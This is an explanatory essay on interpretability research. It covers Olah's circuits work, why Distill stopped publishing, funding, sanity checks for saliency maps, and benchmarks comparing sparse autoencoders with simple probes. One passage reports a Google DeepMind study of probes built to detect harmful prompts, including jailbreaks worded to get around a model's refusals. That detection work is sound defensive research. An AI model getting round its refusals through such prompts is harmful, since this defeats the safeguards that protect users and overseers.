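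Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, and the essay appeared in March 2020, after thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. One foundational project takes about as long in the example of the student with four years. But Olah's team worked at OpenAI, which supported the research, and colleagues built the team's software.

A finished piece of circuits research might describe one family of neurons, which the journal Distill called "a small and unusual topic for a paper". It therefore published the research as a "thread", a growing collection of short, early-stage articles with commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Earlier contributors decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Nine articles appeared between March 2020 and April 2021.

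### Why the editors stopped

About a year after the journal's formal launch, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. But the journal had published only 12 papers, and its volunteer editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping authors with a single article. The prize had attracted 59 entries, some of them whole lecture series, and the editors had not yet managed to choose a winner.

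The editors of Distill suspended the journal in July 2021. They had hoped that publishing in a journal would earn people ordinary academic rewards for unusual work, and that more people would then produce it. They no longer believed this, because open-minded institutions seemed to take good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were unmoved by Distill's status as a journal (Distill, 2021). The editors also concluded that the main obstacles were the enormous effort the articles took and the shortage of people with both the scientific and the design skills to make them, rather than the lack of a venue.

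The editors' roles also conflicted, because they coached authors and then had to accept or reject their papers. Some of their help amounted to co-authorship, but an editor who became a co-author could no longer judge the paper independently. Critics complained when editors published their own articles in Distill, so the journal turned down several that the editors thought valuable. By the end, the editors were burnt out, and the review process had become slow and much like any other journal's.

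Distill was in effect a five-year trial of giving unusual work an official venue as a remedy for bad incentives. Its editors concluded that the main obstacle was the effort an article took. They didn't measure whether publishing in Distill helped anyone get a job, so this is only an informed opinion, but it is fairly credible because they were judging their own project and had every reason to want it to work. If they were right, more academic credit would not have produced many more articles unless someone had also paid for the designers and the time.

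### Publishing without a journal

Olah and several colleagues from the circuits project moved to Anthropic, an AI company, where they turned from image classifiers to language models. They publish on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* website. According to the site, they would previously have submitted their work to Distill, but with Distill suspended, they followed the example of researchers who had built websites for their projects.

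The first articles appeared in December 2021, five months after Distill stopped. One gave a mathematical framework for analyzing transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Later articles covered induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue a repeated pattern, and a theory of why networks represent several concepts with one neuron. In October 2023 the site published the sparse autoencoder work by Bricken and colleagues. The site was still active in July 2026, when RSS Parrot's automated feed *Transformer Circuits Thread* listed a new article about which of Claude's internal representations the model can report on.

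The site also publishes results too small or uncertain for a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. One note in that edition reports a bug in a method for reviving unused dictionary items, and says that removing the bug made training slightly worse. The team later changed its mind about the method and said so in a notice above the note. Few conferences would have published such a note, and a conference paper is much harder to correct.

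In Latent Space's interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of one of Anthropic's 2025 papers on tracing circuits, explained that team members laid out each large diagram by hand, using tools built by colleagues who specialise in data visualisation. He thought the effort was worthwhile. When someone at a team meeting asked who had joined partly because of reading one of these papers, everyone raised a hand. Attracting recruits this way matters a great deal to a company that wants to hire, though a university department would struggle to count it as academic credit.

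Company researchers who self-publish don't have to satisfy conference reviewers, but their employer still decides what they can release. Olah has said that Anthropic doesn't consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal procedure for difficult cases. Outsiders can't tell from the company's website which results it has held back.

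### The case for qualitative results

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and a colleague, Adam Jermyn, also defended the kind of evidence their field relied on. They argued that most scientists train in mature fields and learn habits there that can mislead them in a young one. Researchers in a mature field often know which few hypotheses could be true, so they can choose a measurement that will distinguish between them. Interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. A nineteenth-century physicist listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and no measurement that only compared the listed explanations would have revealed the omission.

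They use Anscombe's quartet to show what a summary number can hide. Its four sets of points have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation, but they look different on a graph. One looks like a noisy straight line and another like a smooth curve. The third is a perfect line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with one point outside it.

Olah and Jermyn gave two reasons why researchers still like summary statistics. The first is that every field already has tools for plotting and comparing single numbers, while richer data may need custom software to view. The second is professional safety, because a researcher who presents results in a common format is easy to defend as, at worst, still doing recognisable science. Olah and Jermyn criticised papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property and then measure it with great care.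 The error bars in such papers show how precise the measurement is, but not whether the metric tracks the property.

One proposal was to look for patterns too detailed to come from chance or from the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, nobody needed a significance test to rule out noise, no matter how many dull samples he had looked at first. But the pattern has to come from the network being studied. Some saliency maps look richly structured because they mostly reproduce the edges of the input image, so their structure isn't good evidence about the network.

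Hooke's cells are a convenient example because we now know he was right. Olah and Jermyn conceded that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". Researchers can find a real pattern but explain it wrongly, and a team that has studied its own pictures for months will have trouble noticing the mistake. For instance, a dictionary item that seems to represent legal language may actually respond to long sentences. A dozen striking examples would look the same either way, so a reader would also want to see randomly chosen examples and short legal sentences.

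### A better score and worse features

Olah and Jermyn's best evidence against trusting metrics came from a failure at Anthropic, which the team had described in its February 2024 update. The penalty in the basic sparse autoencoder charges for every unit of activation, so it makes the network use few dictionary items but also shrinks the ones it does use. To stop the shrinkage, Anthropic's researchers replaced the penalty for an activation $x$ with

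$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx).$$

For small activations this rises almost linearly with slope $A$, like the old penalty, but for large ones it levels off at $A/B$. With $A = B = 1$, both penalties are about 0.1 for an activation of 0.1. For an activation of 5, the old penalty is 5 and the new one is only about 1, so the new penalty puts almost no pressure on a strongly active item to shrink.

The researchers compared the two on how many items were active at once and how much of the language model's performance was preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The new penalty gave a better trade-off between these measures, often by a wide margin, but people found the items much harder to interpret. More of them were active very often, in some cases on over 10% of inputs, which makes it hard to say what an item stands for. The researchers tried a wide range of values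 for $A$ and $B$ and several changes to the design. None of these fixed the problem, and they set the idea aside.

Someone writing for a conference could have stopped after the first comparison. The result was new, beat the standard method on accepted measures and came with a sensible explanation, so a reviewer who saw only the numbers would have had little reason to object. But those measures left out how readable the items were, which was the property everyone wanted. The case doesn't show how often this happens, and later work on other variants did compare readability. Researchers could also have tested readability quantitatively by asking people to rate randomly chosen items without telling them which penalty had produced each one.

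### Hard to judge and hard to publish

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a similar account in a 2022 online exchange. Asked by a reader why AI safety researchers paid so little attention to the large academic literature on interpretability, he answered that rigorous mechanistic work is difficult, often qualitative, and poorly suited to a research culture built around benchmarks. He added that the field was pre-paradigmatic, which made research harder to do, judge and publish.

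Nanda's argument holds even if no one craves publications. A student's collaborators may need them even if the student doesn't, and a responsible supervisor looks after the student's career. Nanda thought that if mechanistic work is much harder to publish, a good supervisor should probably steer students away from it, within reason. The student with four years could therefore end up doing incremental work without calculating the odds.

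Nanda was unsure about all this, and said that academic interpretability might be better than he thought and that he might simply be biased towards his own kind of work. He also expected publication to get easier, and it seems to have done so. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, a list of his publications, includes papers from 2025 at ICLR and ICML and in TMLR. One established researcher's record is weak evidence about a beginner's chances, but the rapid growth in conference papers on mechanistic interpretability also suggests that publishing has become easier.

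Beginners have another reason to do incremental work. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises them to start with projects of one to five days and to learn the skills with quick feedback first. Choosing a good problem takes longer to learn, so he suggests avoiding it at first, for instance by extending an existing paper or taking a problem from a mentor. This is sensible advice, and a fast-growing field has many beginners, so some of its incremental papers may be training exercises that would exist under almost any system of rewards.

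### What authors lose without reviewers

Distill's editors favoured self-publication for most papers but listed several benefits of journal review. It can catch errors, save readers from papers not worth their time, give junior researchers feedback, and make groups at different institutions respond to each other's criticism. Double-blind review may also be fairer to unknown authors. The editors doubted that journals did these things efficiently, and thought authors often got faster and more useful comments by asking colleagues before publication.

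Olah's team got some outside criticism that way. *Zoom In* thanks the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing the team in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which plot how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus varies. The team added such tests and thought they made the work much stronger. But authors choose whom to ask, and a well-known team at a rich company can get a busy expert's attention more easily than an unknown student.

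Informal review can also miss a whole literature. When circuits researchers took up language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the internals of these models for about five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers didn't engage with that community, and often reinvented its methods and repeated its debates. Earlier researchers had already learned, for example, that a probe can appear to extract information even from random representations, so its accuracy means little without a proper baseline. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often have reading lists that start with work from 2021 or 2022, which leaves beginners to rediscover such lessons.

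*Unboxing the Black Box* reports the same complaint and the reply from mechanistic researchers that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models. Both sides are partly right. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies of single components by explaining how pairs interact. A conference reviewer from natural language processing might have improved such a paper by demanding citations and baselines, or rejected it for looking too familiar.

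Researchers who publish on a website also risk getting less academic credit. Distill's experience suggests that a good article won't make a conservative hiring committee take the website it appears on more seriously. Anthropic's employees can ignore this because they already have jobs, but a doctoral student who publishes the same way takes a much larger risk.

### New directions that came through conferences

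In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions by any classifier, at the data mining conference KDD. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or hiding patches of an image, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients show which words or patches mattered near that input.

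The husky and wolf example that Nauta and colleagues use comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. LIME was new in a useful way because it worked on any classifier without access to its internals, and many later methods built on it. Reviewers could also quickly understand the evidence for it.

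In a 2021 EMNLP paper on key-value memories, Geva and colleagues studied the feed-forward layers of a 16-layer language model. These layers process each position in a text separately and hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, but most earlier research had concentrated on attention, which moves information between positions. Geva and colleagues described each layer as holding many pairs of vectors. The key in each pair responds to a pattern in the text, and the value makes certain next words more likely. To test this, they took ten keys from each layer, found the pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked people to describe what the texts had in common. The annotators found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to surface patterns such as a shared last word, and keys in upper layers to shared topics.

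That evidence is largely qualitative, and it passed review at a major conference. But the researchers sampled the keys at random and counted the annotators' answers, so readers didn't have to rely on a few hand-picked pictures.

Meng, Bau and colleagues built on this idea in a 2022 NeurIPS paper on locating and editing facts. They gave a language model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations as it predicted "Seattle". They ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually made it fail, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last word of the subject, had a strong effect. The team then treated one such layer as a store of keys and values and changed its weights to insert a new fact. They called this method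 ROME and used it to make a model answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

This paper asked a new question and also reported scores against other editing methods, so reviewers could judge both its novelty and its performance. The same is more or less true of LIME. *Zoom In* had no comparable number. Conferences may therefore accept a new direction more readily when it comes with a test that reviewers recognise than when researchers have to spend years working out what to test.

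Cunningham and colleagues posted their work on sparse autoencoders in September 2023 and presented it at ICLR the following year. Bricken and colleagues published theirs on Anthropic's website in October 2023. The idea evidently didn't depend on a particular venue, though both groups were building on questions raised by the circuits programme.

Researchers in natural language processing also gained space for interpretability at their field's existing conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many people who analysed language models had struggled to find an audience before the BlackBoxNLP workshop began in 2018. The workshop immediately became one of the most popular at its conference, and the ACL conference added an interpretability track in 2020. This suggests that existing venues can make room for a new kind of work within a few years, at least when enough people want it.

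The circuits programme therefore isn't typical of how new directions in interpretability have been published. It may be more typical of long, exploratory programmes with qualitative results, but there are few others to compare it with. The researchers also chose to publish in Distill, where Olah was an editor, so the case can't show that a conference would have rejected the work.

### Who paid, and what they asked for

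OpenAI and then Anthropic paid for most of the circuits programme, but neither has published a budget for it. Ameisen remarked, half joking, that Anthropic had spent "millions" and the time of tens of people to establish that a language model plans ahead when it writes poetry. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues likewise lists companies or non-profits as the employers of most contributors, although several worked at universities.

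A salary is in some ways the best funding for a long, uncertain project. It has no fixed end date and needn't depend on a list of promised results, so a team can spend two years studying neurons if its managers agree. But managers can also change the team's direction, which universities rarely do to a tenured professor. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical goals.

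Government funders have tended to specify what they want. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran its Explainable AI programme for four years from 2017, in phases of 18 and 30 months. It funded eleven teams to build systems that could explain their decisions and another to study the psychology of explanation. Oregon State University received about $6.5 million. Teams had to test their explanations on users, and the programme was also meant to produce a software library for building other explainable systems.

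Four years is longer than most grants allow, and DARPA required the user studies that most interpretability papers leave out. But teams needed something to show users well before the four years ended. These terms would have suited LIME but not Olah's early work on neurons, which took about two years to produce an introductory essay.

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University. The money pays for a shared computing service that lets researchers inspect and change the activations of large open models they couldn't afford to run themselves. The project has to deliver a working service, but its users can bring any question, including one that leads nowhere. The service makes exploration cheaper but doesn't change how committees reward it. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, cheaper research alone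 isn't enough to make researchers attempt moonshots.

In 2025, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, including several in interpretability. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and grants could pay for anything from computing costs to a new organisation. In July, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which had more than £15 million in funding, offered grants of up to £1 million and included interpretability among its topics. The US government's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability and related problems but gave no budget.

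These calls cover more kinds of project than DARPA's did, and a short first application means less work to propose a strange idea. Neither feature gives researchers security if the idea fails. That security depends mainly on how long a grant lasts, whether its holder can change direction, and what happens at renewal. The Howard Hughes appointments were generous on all three. A large one-year grant would offer much less protection, even if the call asked for bold ideas.

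Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. That could fund more basic research than most university groups can afford, but a start-up eventually needs customers, so it has a strong reason to favour methods they will pay to use.

Money also affects what researchers call their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the field's financial and social circumstances now encourage researchers in natural language processing to adopt the label "mechanistic". If funders want mechanistic interpretability, some researchers will apply the name to existing projects. The number of papers or proposals labelled mechanistic could then surge even if the research had hardly changed.

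### What the successes leave out

The venue or funder that is best at producing new directions can't be identified from well-known successes alone, because nobody has counted the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies fund 10 long programmes at $10 million each, and 3 open new directions. Universities fund 200 smaller projects at $500,000 each, and 12 open new directions. Universities have more successes, but companies have the higher success rate, at 30% against 6%. Both groups spent $100 million, so universities spent less per new direction, about $8 million against $33 million for companies.

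Olah's circuits team had secure jobs, engineers, time, an established reputation and a place to publish, and because it had them all together, its history can't show which mattered most to its success. The team might have done equally well with ordinary conference papers, or failed without salaries even if it had published in Distill. Publicity also affects which work counts as foundational, because that status depends on having followers, and a direction with beautiful diagrams and a famous employer will attract them more easily than an equally good idea from an unknown student.

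Funders could fill some of the gap. They know which proposals they rejected and which grants produced nothing, and they could check five years later what became of both. A company could do the same with internal projects it stopped, but it would have less reason to publish the results.

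## Controlled tests of whether successive improvements added up

Once a few dozen papers have improved on an idea, researchers can test what the improvements achieved by comparing the old and new versions with each other and with a simple baseline. They have done this for two much-studied lines of work in interpretability, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders.

### How researchers tried to improve saliency maps

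An image classifier computes a score $S(x)$ for each class from the pixel values $x$. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

which gives each pixel one number: how fast the score rises or falls when that pixel changes slightly. Take a toy classifier with two pixels and the score $S = 3x_1 - x_2$. Its map is $(3, -1)$, so the first pixel matters more and the second pushes the score down. If training had produced the weights 1 and 4 instead, the map would be $(1, 4)$. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the image, but the calculation is the same in principle.

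Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be noisy. They can also miss important pixels, because once a score has levelled off, small changes to the pixels that raised it no longer make much difference. Researchers later tried several fixes. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many steps between a blank image and the real one, so a pixel still gets credit if the score levelled off along the way. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. Guided backpropagation, which dates from 2014, sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation to recover pixel-level detail.

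Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a prediction looks like, so it was hard to tell whether these changes were improvements. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) noted that visual appeal had often guided the choice of method.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. After each step, they measured how much the saliency map still resembled the original.

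In a second test they shuffled the labels in the training data. Their network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but it couldn't learn any real relationship between images and labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of someone assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have been about how scans relate to diagnoses.

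Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the first test their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Such maps can therefore outline a bird neatly even if the network can't recognise birds.

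Integrated gradients and the method that multiplies gradients by pixel values gave mixed results. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the maps still resembled the originals if one ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When the signs were included, the correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost at once. Multiplying by pixel values explains much of the resemblance. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero, and only the digit can appear in the map, whatever the network has learned.

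So two of the refinements did worse than the plain gradient they were meant to improve on, and two others kept part of the original image in the pictures they produced. Passing the test doesn't prove much, because a method that turned the network's weights into meaningless noise would also pass, since different weights would give different noise. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

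### What later work disputed and added

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images and the task. The researchers made images of two objects and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object the network had learned to recognise, while the map of a random network covered both. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either.

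That is a serious objection to the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network, but it doesn't make the method reliable for ordinary photographs. If a picture contains only one bird and the method outlines it neatly, a viewer still can't tell whether the outline comes from the network or the image.

A second re-examination, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), came closer to the original findings. Every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation produced different outputs when the weights were randomized. But some results depended on how the researchers generated the random weights.

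Later researchers have kept using the test as an easy way to reject bad saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both versions to networks that locate objects as well as name them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduced a classifier with built-in saliency maps, used the weight test to check that its own maps changed.

### What each kind of sparse autoencoder repairs

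Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a more explicit goal than saliency maps. Their basic objective is the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, and that penalty causes a defect that is easy to calculate. Suppose an activation vector contains one dictionary item of unit length with a true strength of $a$. Training then favours the coefficient $f$ that minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

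which is $f = a - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 1, an item with a true strength of 5 gets a coefficient of 4.5, and one with a strength of 0.4 disappears altogether, since coefficients can't be negative. Researchers call this shrinkage.

Another defect, absorption, occurs because training rewards the SAE for keeping few items active. The word "short" could activate both an item for words that start with S and an item for "short" itself. The SAE earns more of this reward if the item for "short" also carries the information about the first letter and the general item stays inactive. A researcher would then find an item that appears to detect words starting with S but misses a few of them for no obvious reason.

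| Variant | What it changes | Defect it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Separates the decision to activate an item from the estimate of its strength | Shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each item, removes values below it and leaves the rest unchanged | Silencing weak activations also weakens strong ones |
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and drops the penalty | Shrinkage, and the need to tune $\lambda$ |
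| BatchTopK | Shares the budget of active items across a batch of inputs | Simple and complex inputs get the same number of items |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, so that a small set of items has to work without the rest | Absorption, and general items that split into narrow ones |

These are sensible repairs to real problems. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) claimed a Pareto improvement over earlier training methods, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another. The usual measures were how few items were active and how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. A repair for shrinkage should improve that trade-off, but a repair for absorption can make it worse, because absorption reduces the number of active items.

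### Whether better reconstruction carried over

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types under matched conditions and scored them on eight measures. Each SAE had a dictionary of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 items. The main results come from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google.

One of the eight measures was reconstruction, the usual one. The researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's version and measure how much worse the model predicts text. For example, suppose the model's error is normally 2, rises to 10 with the activations set to zero, and is 2.4 with the SAE's version. The SAE has then recovered $(10 - 2.4)/(10 - 2)$, or 95%, of what the activations contribute.

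Some of the other measures were closer to practical tasks. In one, Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learned to rely partly on gender. They then removed the SAE items most closely linked to gender and checked whether the classifier got better at identifying the professions of both men and women. Removing these items helps only if the SAE has separate items for gender and profession.

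The rankings differed. With fewer than 100 items active, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction and Matryoshka came fifth of the seven types. Yet in the range of sparsity that researchers normally use, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and the classifier test. A team that chose variants by reconstruction alone would have had good reason to drop it. (Anthropic's researchers had seen the opposite problem with their tanh penalty, which improved the usual scores and made the items harder to read.)

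Some improvements did carry over to the later variants, as the basic SAE did worse than the other types on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and received higher readability scores, but in most types they also showed more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse in this respect. Matryoshka's advantage on the classifier test didn't appear in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model has weaker representations of concepts such as professions.

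### Problems with the benchmark

Chanin (2026), who had helped build the benchmark, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two did badly, the gender-and-profession test and a related one in which removing the items for one class should damage that class's classifier but not the others. When Chanin removed 500 items, scores on both tests fell during training, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the gender-and-profession test, scores for two of four SAEs also fell during training when Chanin removed only ten items.

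Two of Matryoshka's five wins came on these two tests, and those two should now count for much less. Its absorption result still stands, although Chanin's audit excluded that measure because it diagnoses one specific failure.

Scores on the second of the flawed tests also varied by chance. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, removing 50 items each time, the average score was 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.083, almost as much as the average score, for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. The most reliable test used 113 datasets instead of five and could detect differences of less than 0.01.

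Incremental papers usually compare similar methods, so Chanin also trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in only one setting, three times each with different random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures separated the versions with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each version once could have reported an improvement that was mostly luck, or missed a real one.

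Karvonen and colleagues also ran a check much like the one for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on a language model and on a copy of it with random weights, then had another language model judge how readable the items were. The SAEs from the trained model were much better at picking out known concepts, so training the language model clearly affected what the SAEs found. But they scored only slightly higher on readability, so a good readability score is poor evidence that an item reflects something the model has learned.

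Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial data, where they know which features they put in. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. This shows that an SAE can miss most of the features it is supposed to find, but real activations may have a different structure, so the figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for language models.

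### AxBench, worked through

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with much simpler methods on two tasks. The first was to detect whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second was steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that the concept appears in its answer. The paper tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from an existing list of labels for SAE items, which ought to have helped the SAEs.

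For each concept, a language model helped produce 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it. One of the simple methods, difference in means, averages the studied model's activations over each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction that researchers can use for both detection and steering. The SAE method instead uses the single dictionary item whose label matches the concept.

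| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE item chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE item chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

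In the detection test, the SAE dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the automatic labels pointed to a different item. Items chosen by label scored 0.735, 0.755, 0.631 and 0.659 in the four places, an average of 0.695, while difference in means scored 0.942. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose whichever item best separated the training examples, the average rose to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap.

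However, choosing the item this way requires labelled examples, and the main advantage of an SAE is that it does not need them. Anyone who has labelled examples can get a slightly better detector by subtracting two averages, without training an SAE. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that text from a language model has statistical quirks that such a classifier can exploit, so the detection task may have been too easy to reveal much about what goes on inside a model.

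For steering, a language model gave every answer up to two points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs, and using labelled examples to choose SAE features didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAEs, so a method that detects concepts well doesn't necessarily steer well.

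Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the poor result to the labels, which tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to choose and label the items, and SAEs then came close to LoRA's steering score. This large improvement suggests that the original comparison underestimated what the dictionaries could do. However, it still leaves SAEs behind prompting, which beat LoRA in all four of the original settings, and it again relies on supervision.

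### Probes for harmful requests

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had good reason to want SAEs to work. Its members had developed the gated and JumpReLU variants, and an earlier progress update listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science behind them.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the team's attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted a detector that would also work on unfamiliar prompts, including new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusal to help. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If the harmful prompts happened to be longer, for example, the probe might learn to detect length. The team expected a probe that used only a few readable items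 from an SAE to be less likely to make this mistake.

However, ordinary linear probes did nearly perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse. Because of this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and it later moved towards more practical goals. Smith and colleagues also stressed that the ordinary probes were effective and needed few resources. The result is persuasive partly because the team would have preferred the opposite, but the baseline left almost no room for improvement on this task.

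In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets, under difficult conditions that they thought should favour SAEs. The SAE probes did better on some individual datasets but had lower average scores in every condition. A practitioner might still benefit from trying both kinds of probe and using whichever worked better, so they also tested combinations of methods. Including SAE probes brought no consistent benefit over combining baselines alone.

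*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly misled the researchers at first. They had wanted SAEs to win, but the advantage disappeared each time they looked harder for a strong baseline. Newer SAEs had better reconstruction, though the post warns that this may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

### What sparse autoencoders have delivered

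All of these probing and steering tests start with a concept somebody has already chosen, but SAEs were meant to help researchers who don't yet know what to look for. A linear probe can't find an unexpected concept, because someone has to label examples of it first. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend considering supervised methods when the concepts are known, and treat open-ended exploration as what SAEs were designed for. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it makes their success harder to measure, because someone would have to count useful discoveries and check whether a simpler method could have made them.

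Researchers have had some individual successes with SAEs, using them to find and remove bias in a classifier, to identify undesirable features in a model that predicts human preferences, and to stop a language model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, in its code. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that such results are promising but note that each paper studied one example in detail, with baselines of varying quality. In SAEBench, language models described SAE items more accurately than single neurons, so the method did make progress on the problem it was meant to solve.

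SAEs have also led to other tools, such as the transcoder, which predicts what a part of the network will output from its input. Its items therefore describe a computation, whereas an SAE's items describe a snapshot of the network's activity. Anthropic's researchers extended this idea across layers to trace circuits in language models. Barez and colleagues report that in one 18-layer model, replacing the original computations with the transcoder's versions preserved the model's most likely next word on only about half of the prompts. The tool can match the model's output exactly on a particular prompt, but only when researchers add corrections for its errors and hold other parts of the model fixed.

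The variants have clearly fixed some defects. Gated and TopK SAEs avoid the shrinkage that the old penalty caused, and Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption. BatchTopK lets complicated inputs use more items. Researchers can also revive dead items, which almost never activate and can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE.

Stability is a more basic problem. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their items, although common and clear items are more likely to reappear. If so, a researcher who finds an interesting item can't assume that another run would also find it. More accurate reconstruction doesn't show that it would, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

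Barez and colleagues also say that researchers propose new variants faster than anyone can study and replicate the existing ones. This isn't surprising, since about three-quarters of recent conference papers in the field offered mainly a new method.

### Why the gains didn't carry over

Researchers have reasons to use reconstruction besides wanting to publish improvements on a standard score. It is quick to calculate, needs no labels and works on any SAE, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to use instead. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also relied on it when they developed the TopK, gated and JumpReLU variants. They may have cared about publications too, but they didn't need them for tenure. A researcher with no career worries might also have chosen reconstruction, given the lack of an alternative measure.

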